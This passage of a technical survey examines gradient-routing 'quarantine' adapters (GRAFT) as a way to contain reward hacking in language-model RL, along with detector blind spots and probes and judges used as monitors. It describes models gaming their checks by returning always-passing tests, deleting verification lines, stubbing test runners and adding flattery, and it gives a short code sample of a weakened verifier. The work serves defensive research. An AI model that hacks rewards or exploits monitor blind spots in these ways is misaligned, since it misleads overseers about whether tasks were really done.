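If the quarantine is too narrow to represent the flagged hacks, the retained parameters still learn nothing from the flagged episodes, but the unlabeled episodes do more harm. A model that performs the detectable hack badly can gain more reward by discovering others, which weakens preempted exploration. The quarantine also does less to raise the probability of undetected hacks in advance, and it has fewer features that could absorb them.

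Sixty-four units were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to learn to replace its test function, but that hack consists of nearly the same few lines of code every time. A quarantine for the many exploits in a commercial training run may need more units. In the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the reserved units held rather little. Even before deletion, the model's knowledge of biology only matched that of an ordinary model after 15% of its training. With 256 reserved units and fewer masks, that figure rose to 70%, but the model also kept more biology after deletion, equivalent to 12% of ordinary training instead of 1%. Shilov and colleagues changed the width and the masks together, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

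A quarantine that is too wide takes in honest skill. Consider an honest, unlabeled episode at the very start of training, when both down-projections are zero and the hidden units respond to the text more or less at random. Under plain gradient descent, each down-projection weight moves in proportion to the value *h* of its hidden unit. The effect of that movement on the output is proportional to *h* again, so each unit contributes about *h*² to the new skill. If the units in both adapters have similar values, each adapter's share of the skill is roughly its share of the units:

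| Quarantine units, beside 64 retained units | Share of the first honest learning in the quarantine |
|---|---|
| 16 | 20% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 256 | 80% |

This calculation covers only the first step, and anchor updates then shift the balance towards the retained adapter. Still, Ward and colleagues mention honest skill settling in the quarantine as a possible reason their method sometimes ends with lower task performance than a reward penalty.

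Narrowing the quarantine is not enough by itself, because the same calculation applies to an undetected hack for which the quarantine has no useful features yet. A quarantine of 16 units would absorb only about a fifth of that hack as well. The developer needs the flagged episodes to teach the quarantine features that help with hacking but not with honest programming.

Roland and colleagues come closest to testing excessive width. When they removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model, they had to narrow its modules and core to get good performance. Each module went from about a tenth of an ordinary MLP's width to 1.25%, or roughly 60 hidden units, and the core went to 95%. All four modules were active and learning on unlabeled text, most of which was general, so wide modules would have had many chances to pick up general knowledge that the core then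 lacked after they were deleted. This is an inference, since Roland and colleagues do not report how the wider modules failed. Still, their result suggests that a width chosen with complete labels may be wrong when labels are incomplete.

The quarantine probably doesn't have to grow in proportion to the model. Shilov and colleagues kept theirs at one attention head and 64 hidden units per block while they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The reserved share of each MLP's hidden units fell from 1/8 to 1/32, yet less Spanish leaked into the retained parameters. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the material to be confined was always Spanish children's stories. A larger coding model may discover more kinds of hack, which would be harder to confine.

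### Starting from a model that already hacks

Deleting a quarantine removes only what the quarantine added. If the frozen model could already hack, that tendency lies outside both adapters and remains after the deletion.

In their main reinforcement-learning experiment, Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the arithmetic-game solutions from Khalifa and colleagues, which included some hacks, so that it would find hacks more consistently. When they then froze the model and added the adapters, it already hacked in 4.7% of its episodes. In 2.0% it replaced the test with one that always passes, in 1.6% it removed the check that each number appears once, and in most of the rest it changed the problem. If the retained adapter had learned nothing, deleting the quarantine would have returned the model to the same 4.7%.

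The retained adapter has to counteract the frozen model to bring the hacking rate below its starting value. It apparently did so in this experiment, since the deployed configuration hacked in 1.6% of episodes on average. On the LeetCode problems in the same two-file format, the hacking rate fell less, from 11.5% to 9.9%.

Such improvements may arise because the quarantine, while switched on, pushes the model towards hacking. Rewarded honest episodes then train both adapters to counter that push, and the retained adapter keeps its part of the correction after the quarantine is deleted. The model may also hack less because it has become better at solving the problems. Neither effect is guaranteed, and a developer who relies on them is no longer relying on the quarantine to contain the hack.

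It is therefore better to add the quarantine before the training stage in which the model first learns to hack. In the arithmetic game, that would mean adding the adapters before fine-tuning and routing any hacks that a detector found among the 15,600 solutions. A developer who notices hacking late, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.7, would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint. Even then, the quarantine may not capture all of the behaviour, because a model can learn about cheating on tests from the ordinary text it trained on before its first programming task.

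## Running the training loop: reinforcement learning and fixed datasets

Ward and colleagues call their training procedure GRAFT, for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. In reinforcement learning, GRAFT is GRPO with a different way of calculating advantages, a separate weight for each type of episode and a modified optimizer. In supervised fine-tuning, it uses most of the same components but trains on a fixed set of written examples.

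### One training step

The batch sizes below come from the run in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned the arithmetic game.

1. Attempt the target problems. With both adapters switched on, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 arithmetic problems. All of these problems allow hacks.
2. Attempt the anchor problems. With the quarantine switched off, the model makes 16 attempts at each of four LeetCode problems, which offer no way to cheat.
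3. Flag hacks. The detector checks the 1,024 arithmetic episodes.
4. Calculate advantages. For each group of 16 attempts at the same problem, subtract the average reward of the *unflagged* attempts from every attempt's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of all 16 rewards.
5. Calculate the gradients, multiplying each episode's contribution by the weights in the table below.
6. Update both adapters with the modified optimizer. The original model stays frozen.

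| Episode | Quarantine during the episode | Weight in the retained adapter | Weight in the quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | On | 0 | 2 |
| Unlabeled | On | 1 | 1 |
| Anchor | Off | 1 | None |

Ward and colleagues split each batch into four parts and ran steps 5 and 6 on each part before the model wrote new episodes.

Step 4 must come before step 5 because an attempt's advantage depends on the rewards of its whole group. Once the advantages are computed, the programmer can weight each episode's gradient separately.

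Each episode takes about as much compute as in ordinary adapter training, although a simple implementation is slower because it has to process each type of episode separately. Knowing when to stop is harder. In some of the small environments, the deployed configuration's hack rate fell only after the reward had levelled off, so a developer who stopped at that point, as is common, would have released a model that hacked more than one trained for longer.

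### A group of four attempts

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times. Two attempts are flagged hacks with a reward of 1, one is an honest success with a reward of 1, and one is an honest failure with a reward of 0.

| Episode | Reward | Advantage with the mean of all four (0.75) | Advantage with the mean of the unflagged two (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Flagged hack | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
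| Honest success | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

(Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, would scale both columns equally.)

The retained adapter learns only from the honest pair. With the ordinary mean, the pair's advantages sum to −0.5, and training pushes the failure down three times as hard as it pushes the success up. This imbalance is typical because flagged hacks tend to earn high rewards, which raise the mean. Ward and colleagues found that the imbalance made the deployed configuration's performance less stable. The two advantages cancel if the mean is taken over only the unflagged attempts.

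A simple model, again invented for illustration, suggests a more serious reason for the correction. Suppose the model has only three possible responses: the flagged hack, the honest success and the honest failure. It currently gives them with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, which matches the group of four. Each response has a score that determines its probability, like the logit in the earlier example, and each adapter adds its own number to every score. Reinforcing a response with advantage *a* raises its score by *a* × (1 − its probability). It also lowers the score of each other response by *a* × that response's probability. These are the total changes after all four episodes, leaving out the learning rate and the standard deviation:

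| | Flagged hack | Honest success | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing, both adapters together | +1.00 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| GRAFT, retained adapter | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| GRAFT, quarantine | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| GRAFT, both adapters together | +1.00 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| GRAFT with the ordinary mean, retained adapter | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| GRAFT without the double weight, both adapters together | +0.50 | +0.75 | −1.25 |

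With the ordinary mean, the retained adapter raises the hack's score by 0.25 even though it never trains on a flagged hack. The negative total makes honest responses less likely overall, which makes the hack more likely. Deleting the quarantined parameters would not undo this. With the corrected mean, the retained adapter does not change the hack's score.

Ward and colleagues justify the correction with the standard result that subtracting a different baseline from the rewards doesn't change what a model learns on average. In the example, this holds for the two adapters together, whose total is the same under either mean. But the retained adapter skips the flagged episodes, so the correction changes what that adapter learns on average as well as steadying the training. In a real model the responses share parameters, so the cancellation won't be exact.

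The correction works less well when a group has few unflagged attempts. Each unflagged attempt's own reward is part of the mean subtracted from it, which multiplies its advantage by 1 − 1/*n* when the group contains *n* unflagged attempts. The advantage shrinks by a tenth when there are ten of them and to zero when there is only one. (If the detector flags the whole group, GRAFT uses the mean of all the rewards, but the retained adapter still learns nothing from it.) If flagged hacks made up 95% of attempts and occurred independently, about 81% of groups of 16 would contain at most one unflagged attempt, and the retained adapter would learn nothing from them. Flagged hacks peaked at 38% in the arithmetic game, so such groups should have been rare there.

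### Why flagged hacks keep their reward and count double

Penalising flagged hacks would favour the ones that the detector misses. In the group of four, setting the reward for flagged hacks to 0 would lower the mean to 0.25, so the flagged hacks would get −0.25 and the unflagged success +0.75. If that success is a missed hack, the penalty would triple its reinforcement, from +0.25 to +0.75. Under GRAFT, a missed hack and a flagged hack with equal rewards both get +0.5, so switching from one to the other brings no extra reinforcement.

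Ward and colleagues double the weight of flagged episodes in the quarantine for the same reason, to keep the detector from becoming an indirect reward signal. An ordinary episode trains two adapters and a flagged episode trains only one, so with single weights, flagged hacks would have about half their normal influence on the model that writes the episodes. In the last row of the table, which uses single weights, the honest success gains more than the hack, whereas without routing it would gain half as much. If that success were an undetected hack, the flag would again have favoured it. The factor of two is exact only if the adapters respond equally, as they do in this simple model. The quarantine may respond more once it has developed stronger hacking features.

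### Keeping Adam from cancelling the weights

Adam divides each parameter's update by the usual size of its gradients, so doubling every gradient a parameter receives would leave its updates unchanged. Ordinary Adam would therefore undo much of the weighting in step 5.

Suppose every episode in a batch would send a gradient of 1 to a given parameter in each adapter. If the detector flags half of the batch, routing reduces the average gradient in the retained adapter to 0.5 and raises it in the quarantine to 1.5. Ordinary Adam divides each by its own usual size, and both parameters take a step of 1:

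| Share of episodes flagged | Ordinary Adam: retained, quarantine | GRAFT's version: retained, quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 50% | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 90% | 1, 1 | 0.1, 1.9 |

GRAFT calculates the usual size from the unrouted gradients, as though every weight were 1. It then divides both parameters' updates by 1, so the steps keep the intended proportions.

In the bottom row, where the detector flags 90% of the episodes, ordinary Adam would let the remaining tenth move the retained adapter as far as a full batch. Any undetected hacks in that tenth would have ten times their intended effect, just when hacking was most common. To prevent this, the training loop also has to calculate the retained adapter's gradient on flagged episodes, even though it never applies that gradient.

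### The version for fixed datasets

Supervised fine-tuning has no sampled attempts, rewards or advantages. It uses the same routing weights and modified Adam as reinforcement learning, and a random 1% of the unlabeled examples serve as anchors.

Ward and colleagues used this version for their 32-billion-parameter model, with 48 transcripts per batch and five passes through the data. The model therefore trained on each undetected hack five times, whether or not it tended to hack. In on-policy training, the number of undetected hacks depends on how often the model hacks.

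The difference shows up in the size of the expected update. Take a hack with probability *p* and a single logit that controls it. In a fixed dataset, each example of the hack changes the logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, which shrinks as the model learns. On policy, the model must first produce the hack, which happens with probability *p*. If the advantage stays fixed, the expected update per attempt is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*). The following values illustrate the formulas and are not measurements:

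| Probability of the hack | Fixed dataset, 1 − *p* | On policy, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

When the model hacks in 2% of its attempts, an example in a fixed dataset teaches the hack 50 times as strongly as an average on-policy attempt. At 95%, the two are almost equal. With one example or attempt per step and a small, constant learning rate, on-policy training would need about twelve times as many steps as training on the fixed dataset to raise the hack rate from 2% to 50%, but only about a fifth more to raise it from 50% to 95%.

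In GRPO, the advantage changes with the hack rate *p*. If the hack is the only way to earn a reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes the expected update in a large group proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.14 at a hack rate of 2%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.22 at 95%. Rare hacks then spread faster than in the table, which holds the advantage fixed, but they still start slowly. At a 2% hack rate, about 72% of groups of 16 would contain no hacks.

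This affects the quarantine's head start. In a fixed dataset, undetected hacks produce their largest updates at the beginning, before the quarantine has learned much from the labeled ones. A developer could reduce this risk by putting the labeled hacks first and letting the quarantine keep learning afterwards. In on-policy training, a rare undetected hack has little effect early on, so the quarantine has time to learn the detectable hacks first if they are more common.

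### Hacks in the anchor episodes

With the quarantine off during an anchor update, whatever the model learns from a hack goes into parameters that the developer will release.

A fixed dataset limits this exposure. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, Ward and colleagues drew their anchors at random from the unlabeled transcripts, about 44% of which were hacks. Hacks in anchor updates therefore made up less than half a percent of the training data, and that share could not grow.

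In reinforcement learning, a low rate of hacking in the anchor episodes can grow. Suppose the deployed configuration hacks in 2% of its anchor episodes and the hacks earn full reward. Each update makes hacks slightly more common in the next batch of anchor episodes, and by the formula above the updates keep getting larger until the hack rate reaches 50%. If GRAFT ran on anchor episodes alone, it would be ordinary GRPO applied to the retained adapter. An anchor environment that allows hacks therefore trains the released model to hack as usual, but with fewer episodes. Anchors were about 6% of each batch in the arithmetic run, and such a small share would slow this process but not stop it.

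The anchor environment must therefore make cheating impossible or at least easy to detect. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers could use easier problems, whose environments they can check more thoroughly. The problems also have to resemble the target task closely enough for training on them to help. For their 135-million-parameter models, the researchers struggled to design anchor environments that differed meaningfully from the original ones but were still similar enough to be useful.

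The experiments used the original environments instead and took two points off the reward for each flagged anchor episode. This brings back the incentive that GRAFT is meant to avoid, because an undetected hack in an anchor episode keeps its full reward. But the penalty covered only 128 of the 640 episodes in each batch, and half of all prompts did not allow a hack. The deployed configurations still hacked less than models trained with a penalty throughout, which shows that some exposure to the detector can be tolerable, but not how much.

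### Speeding up a run with ready-made hacks

Hacks can take a long time to appear on policy, which gives researchers a reason to add some from elsewhere. But this can spoil a test of quarantining, as an experiment in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* shows. In the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on LeetCode problems with a loophole in the grading. For the first 30 steps, each batch of about 32 episodes included four ready-made hacks. This shortened the run from more than 40 hours to five.

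The author routed each episode using a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity computed from pairs of hacking and honest solutions. The deployed configuration hacked on none of the test problems, compared with 32% for a model trained without routing. But a vector computed from the contrast between vampires and werewolves did just as well, and even a random direction reduced hacking to 9%.

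This happened because all the ready-made episodes were hacks, while almost none of the model's own early attempts were. Any direction that distinguished the two sources therefore also separated hacks from other attempts. The author recommends adding an equal number of honest solutions from the same source as the ready-made hacks, but notes that the mixture still differs from a normal run.

If most of the flagged hacks come from a source other than the model, the quarantine may learn features of that source's style, which would do little to help it absorb hacks the model later invents. A good detector would not prevent this. Ward and colleagues avoided mixing the two kinds of data by fine-tuning on solutions containing hacks before they added the adapters, though this left some hacking in the frozen model.

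### The first test, on a five-by-five grid

Cloud and colleagues had tested gradient routing in reinforcement learning two years earlier, on a network of about 273,000 parameters. The network controlled an agent on a grid of 25 squares, one marked Diamond and one marked Ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to go to Diamond. Each episode ended when the agent reached either marked square or had made 32 moves.

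They could see which square the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. A random draw at the start of each episode decided this separately for each square, with a chance of oversight as low as 1%. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could limit its good behavior to those squares.

The network contained two experts, one for each square, and a *gate*, a smaller network that decided how much of each expert's output to use. Reaching either square, Diamond or Ghost, earned a reward of 1. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, the episode updated only that square's expert, and an extra term in the training objective taught the gate to rely on that expert. All other episodes updated both experts. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the Diamond expert controlled the agent.

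As in GRAFT, the labels decided where learning took place and left the reward alone. Two simpler methods used the labels to change the reward or select the data:

- Penalising known visits to Ghost produced an agent that avoided Ghost under oversight and went there when it was closer than Diamond and nobody was checking.
- Training only on episodes with a known outcome failed to teach the shortest route to Diamond when oversight was below 40%, however long the training lasted. The remaining episodes were not a random sample, because the agent's own choices affected which ones had labels.

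With 5% oversight, the routed agent performed about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30% oversight. It still achieved a meaningful score with 1%.

The experiment also showed that deleting the Ghost expert removed the agent's attraction to Ghost without teaching it to avoid Ghost. Cloud and colleagues compared this routed agent with one trained on a random sample of episodes with true outcomes, a sample that a developer in this situation could not obtain. At 10% oversight, the comparison agent needed three to four times as much training to catch up but eventually scored higher. The routed agent rarely sought out Ghost, but it walked into Ghost whenever the shortest path to Diamond led through it. Similarly, a coding model whose quarantined parameters have been deleted has not learned that rewriting tests is wrong, and might still do it for some other reason.

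The problem was easier in the grid than it would be in a coding environment. The labels were always correct and covered good outcomes as well as bad ones, and the unlabeled visits to Ghost were the same kind of behaviour as the labeled ones. The result also depended on the gate, which GRAFT doesn't have. When the researchers replaced the gate with an equal mixture of the two experts, the experts began to specialise but on average stopped being specialised as training went on.

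*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, a LessWrong post, argues that the comparison was unfair to the penalty. The critics repeated the experiment and found that the penalised agent did well at first but got worse as it learned to exploit the missing oversight. They set aside some of the labeled episodes, tested the agent on them at intervals and kept the version with the best score. With this *early stopping*, the simple penalty performed about as well as gradient routing, though slightly worse at 1% oversight.

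The criticism weakens the grid experiment as evidence that routing is necessary. Early stopping takes little effort, so any test of quarantining should include it. But it works only if the held-out labels reveal the bad behaviour. In the grid, oversight was random and accurate, so even a small sample included visits to Ghost. A detector that misses all hard-coded answers would give a high score to a model that had switched to hard-coding, and the developer would keep the wrong version. To catch this, the developer would need people or a better detector to examine a random sample of episodes. Even then, if training stopped before hacking became dominant, the model would miss out on any honest skill it would have learned afterwards.

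## Exploits of a kind the detector does not recognise

A blind spot does more harm than an equal number of random misses, because training can push the model toward the exploits the detector misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on LeetCode problems whose tests the model could overwrite, deducting points from flagged attempts. They simulated detectors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels at random. These detectors, with 70% or 90% accuracy, held back hacking at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

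A detector that catches most hacks can still leave one kind of hack earning more than an honest attempt. A hack earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it. When a detector with 90% accuracy made its errors at random, a hack earned 0.8 points on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5), while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. If ten kinds of hack are equally common, a detector that always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth also catches 90% of hacks, but the tenth kind earns 3.5 points every time. A model trained against a detector can also learn to disguise its hacks.

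A quarantine removes the incentive to switch to the tenth kind, but episodes of that kind still update the retained parameters.

### Three hacks in the arithmetic game

Ward and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B an arithmetic game in which it could cheat in three ways. It could return a test that always passes, remove the check that each number appears once, or change the problem to an easier one. The detector flagged every always-passing test and nothing else.

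Take the numbers 44, 19 and 35 with the target 98. In condensed form, a test without the check looks like this:

```python
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    return abs(eval(expr) - target) < 1e-5
```

The answer `49 * 2` now passes, although neither 49 nor 2 is among the numbers. A rule for detecting tests that always pass doesn't flag this function, because the function still rejects answers with the wrong total.

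Ward and colleagues ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each alternative with three. One alternative was *preventative steering*, which adds a steering vector for hacking to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. It works on the same principle as inoculation prompting.

| Method | Hacking after training | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.7% | 60.2% solved |
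| Ordinary GRPO | Most episodes | Two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | About 26%, by removing the check | Close to GRAFT |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced, not eliminated | Below GRAFT |
| Preventative steering | Reduced, not eliminated | Below GRAFT |
| Training on the LeetCode anchors only | No hacking learned | Slightly above the start |
| Two adapters, no routing, one deleted | About 22% | Same as GRAFT |
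| GRAFT | 1.6% | 79.2% solved |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 0.4% | 77.8% solved |

(The appendix figures put GRAFT's gain in problems solved at 19 percentage points, while the main text gives it as roughly 16.)

The penalty eliminated the always-passing tests, but the model learned to remove the check instead, whatever the size of the penalty. A developer could easily have released such a model. Ward and colleagues ranked the runs by a score that a developer could compute, the training reward minus twice the rate of detectable hacking. Excluding the GRAFT runs, the highest-scoring model was a penalised one that hacked in 28% of its episodes.

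The comparison with inoculation prompting is less certain. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but for inoculation prompting they reused the rate from ordinary GRPO. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both hacking and honest performance.

GRAFT's low hack rate also provides little evidence about absorption, since the two undetected kinds of hack apparently stayed rare because the model had already found an easier one and explored less. The experiment therefore tests the detector's blind spots only when an easy, detectable hack keeps earning reward, not when the model discovers a higher-reward hack late in training.

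### Six environments for a very small model

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In each environment, half of the prompts allowed a hack, and the model could learn to recognise those prompts. In the table, an *intensifier* is one of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite".

| Task | Hack | Form the detector misses | Initial hack rate (undetected part) |
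|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Other words between the repeats | 0.3% (0.2%) |
| Add two numbers | Add intensifiers | No "indeed" | 14.7% (2.8%) |
| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Commas or other text between entries | 4.7% (3.3%) |
| Answer questions about objects | Add intensifiers | Only "indeed" | 8.0% (6.4%) |
| Name a city's country | Add intensifiers | No "indeed" | 3.7% (1.5%) |
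| Answer a persona's question | Add flattery | No "beautiful" | 3.0% (2.0%) |

In the questions about objects, a correct answer earns 1 point, and each different intensifier adds 0.1 if the question is about colour. Suppose the model answers "What color is a banana?" four times. The next table shows the advantages under three training methods, without dividing by the standard deviation. The penalty is 10 points, the value Ward and colleagues used here.

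| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Ordinary GRPO | Penalty | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.0 | No | +0.2 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | +0.3 | −7.2 | +0.4 |
| Indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | +0.3 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Green | 0 | No | −0.8 | +1.7 | −0.7 |

The penalty stops the model from writing "actually". In later groups, "indeed yellow" still scores 0.1 points more than plain "yellow", so the model ends up writing "indeed" consistently. Under GRAFT, the two hacks get the same advantage, but only "actually yellow" goes exclusively to the quarantine. The retained adapter trains on "indeed yellow", with a slightly larger advantage than on the honest answer. Routing alone therefore does not protect against "indeed". Protection has to come from what the quarantine has already learned, such as a general tendency to add an emphatic word to answers about colour.

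With three seeds per environment, GRAFT reduced hacking in the deployed configuration to about zero in all six, including undetected hacks, and the model still improved at its tasks. Penalising or discarding the flagged episodes left a high rate of undetected hacking. In some of the GRAFT runs, the full model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, so a shortage of such hacks can't explain their near absence from the deployed configuration. These results are the best evidence from reinforcement learning that quarantined parameters can absorb hacks the detector misses.

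A penalty for flagged hacks in the anchor updates complicates these results, so Ward and colleagues tried a variant that used only unhackable prompts as anchors. The deployed configuration still didn't hack, even with 16 ordinary episodes for every anchor. By contrast, a penalty failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments even when half of the episodes were anchors. The variant does not show how much honest skill the model gained from routing, because the anchors alone could have taught it the task.

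The environments also favoured the method. Ward and colleagues chose them so that ordinary training would lead to plenty of detectable hacking, and in most of them the missed form is a close variant of the detected one, such as "indeed" and "actually", which are used in nearly the same way. Exploits can have much less in common than this, as a rewritten test file and a table of memorised answers do.

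### When the detector sees the rarer form

The method can fail badly on the addition task. In the original version, the detector flags any answer that contains "indeed" and misses those that contain only the other three intensifiers. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two sets, so that the detector missed answers whose only intensifier was "indeed", the deployed configuration hacked about 60% of the time.

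They made the same swap in the environments with cities and personas, where GRAFT mostly continued to work. They attribute this to the detector still recognising a substantial fraction of the hacks there. The initial hack rates in the addition task are consistent with this explanation. Before training, about 81% of the hacks in that task contained "indeed" (11.9 of 14.7 percentage points). If few answers mixed the two sets of words, the swapped detector would have recognised only about a fifth of the hacks at the start.

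But a low initial share can't be the whole explanation. The detector for questions about objects also missed only "indeed" and recognised just a fifth of the initial hacks, yet GRAFT worked. This is likely because ordinary training made both "indeed" and "actually" frequent in the object task, so the quarantine would have received more and more labelled hacks. In the addition task, "indeed" was dominant from the start and may have stayed so. Ward and colleagues don't report how the flagged share changed during the swapped run, which would test this explanation.

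A developer cannot tell from the detector's output whether the quarantine is getting the head start it needs, because if the detector flags few episodes, the run may contain little hacking or a great deal that the detector does not recognise.

### Do different coding hacks share features?

Whether a quarantine trained on old kinds of hack could absorb a new kind seems to depend on the model. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how hacking generalises.

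EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS-20b had a general tendency to use them without being asked. On this evidence, a quarantine might cover more unseen kinds of exploit in a GPT-OSS model than in a Qwen3 model.

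Qwen3 models do generalise in some settings. Ward and colleagues' quarantine led their Qwen3-8B model to hard-code answers on LeetCode. Khalifa and colleagues found that training another Qwen3-8B model on the arithmetic game raised its hack rate on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 3% to 17%.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied hackable coding environments. The models attempted more hacks in new environments than they had before training. But they often stopped after one attempt and missed opportunities that looked obvious to the researchers. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of particular hacks and only a slight general drive to use them.

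If that is right, absorption would probably work less well on unrecognised exploits. Quarantined parameters that hold one hack would give the model little help with a different one, so the retained parameters could learn the new hack about as easily as the quarantined ones. However, none of these three studies of generalisation looked at where a model stores its hacks. Two hacks can share an early step, such as noticing that a test is editable, even if the model does not readily move from one to the other.

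### Routing with almost no labels

Another way to deal with exploits the detector misses is to stop relying on a detector for particular hacks. A follow-up to the LeetCode experiment with ready-made hacks tested steering vectors without those hacks. In the earlier experiment, even a direction for vampires and werewolves had seemed to work. The follow-up again used Qwen3-4B, and its vectors came from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions.

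A vector is useful for routing only if it picks out hacks with few false alarms, so the author used a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, with a maximum of 1. The best vector made without labels from the run scored 0.45, and the vampire direction scored 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69. Full training runs confirmed that the vectors were too imprecise for routing.

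The author then dropped routing and used the pairs only to initialise the adapter. One half started in the hacking direction and the other in the opposite direction, and the author hoped the first half would absorb the hacks. With both halves switched on, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting the hacking half to its initial state reduced this to 0.195, a drop of about 63%, and left the model solving 17% of the problems honestly.

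A control run with the signs reversed undermines this result. If the initial direction had caused the reduction, deleting the wrong half should have left most of the hacking in place, but the rate after deletion was 0.22, almost as low as in the original run. The evaluation used 32 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the standard error at these rates would be about seven percentage points, so the two results are indistinguishable. Most of the reduction may come from deleting half of what the model had learned. In the invented example with two parameters per adapter, deleting a quarantine that had no head start reduced hacking from 95% to 37%.

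Even a more successful version would still have blind spots, because someone has to write the cheating solutions, or get the model to write them, and these will tend to be of kinds people already know about.

### Recall on unfamiliar hacks

In Ward and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the detectors were simple rules with deliberate blind spots. A commercial developer would more likely use a language model as a judge. The judges that Wong and colleagues tested caught between 67% and 87% of hacks in coding episodes. The judges' prompts described reward hacking in general terms and didn't mention that the tests could be overwritten, so the experiment fairly tests whether a judge can recognise a hack without a rule for it. But it covers only one, rather conspicuous, kind of hack.

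Recall is lower on a wider range of hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 human-checked transcripts covering 54 categories of hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several. Models were worse at detecting hacks that make sense only in the context of the task than hacks visible in the code's form. We would expect this pattern if judges have blind spots of their own.

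Using two judges doesn't necessarily help. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, two judges from different companies agreed with each other on 93.6% of the runs. In the 25 cases that people also checked, each judge matched the human label only 19 times (76%), though this isn't an estimate of overall accuracy because the audit focused on disagreements. In five of those cases, the judges agreed with each other but contradicted the human label, so a developer who trusted their agreement would have missed these errors.

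Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, detected hacks without describing them in advance. They computed the gradient each answer would produce in a few small adapters, compressed it into a short list of numbers and used these lists to sort the answers into two clusters. A strong language model then inspected 16 answers from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the hacks. On programming problems whose prompts leaked a disguised hint, the method reached an F1 score of about 80%. A judge that read the model's reasoning scored about 10%, and a method that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer is already there scored about 60%.

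F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 80% is compatible with any recall between 67% and 100%. The method could also miss hacks that appear late, because it uses only two clusters. A new kind of hack that makes up 1% of the answers is unlikely to get its own cluster and could be grouped with the honest answers.

The most direct measurement of what happens to recall when hacks change comes from outside programming. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies, which it learned to pad with invented facts. Their *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. (They cite gradient routing as an earlier method but tested only penalties and discarding, so none of their results show how a quarantine would cope with such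 a probe.)

### When a new kind is likely to appear

Yudelson and Ivanov varied how their programming tasks ran the tests, so that no single hack would work on all of them. Both models eventually found one that did, which was to replace the programs that run the tests with dummies that always report success. This hack hadn't become dominant when training ended, but the researchers think it might have in a longer run. A detector that compares test files with the originals would miss it, because the hack doesn't change those files.

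Searching a model's reasoning for phrases that reveal cheating would help with only one of the two models. GPT-OSS-120b usually wrote that it was going to cheat, but Kimi K2.5 never did so explicitly in the episodes the researchers saw.

Easier problems can delay hacking. Wong and colleagues replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any detector, 60% of these runs turned to hacking, compared with all of the runs on hard problems, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first brought hacking on sooner than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems are then concentrated at the end, where honest successes are rare. Together, these results favour spreading easy problems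 throughout the run.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when hacking will take over in a larger one. It predicted the median onset with an error of about 11%, and using it to choose the order of problems nearly doubled the number of steps before onset. But it learns from episodes that a detector has already labeled as hacks, so it cannot forecast kinds of hacks that nobody has labeled.

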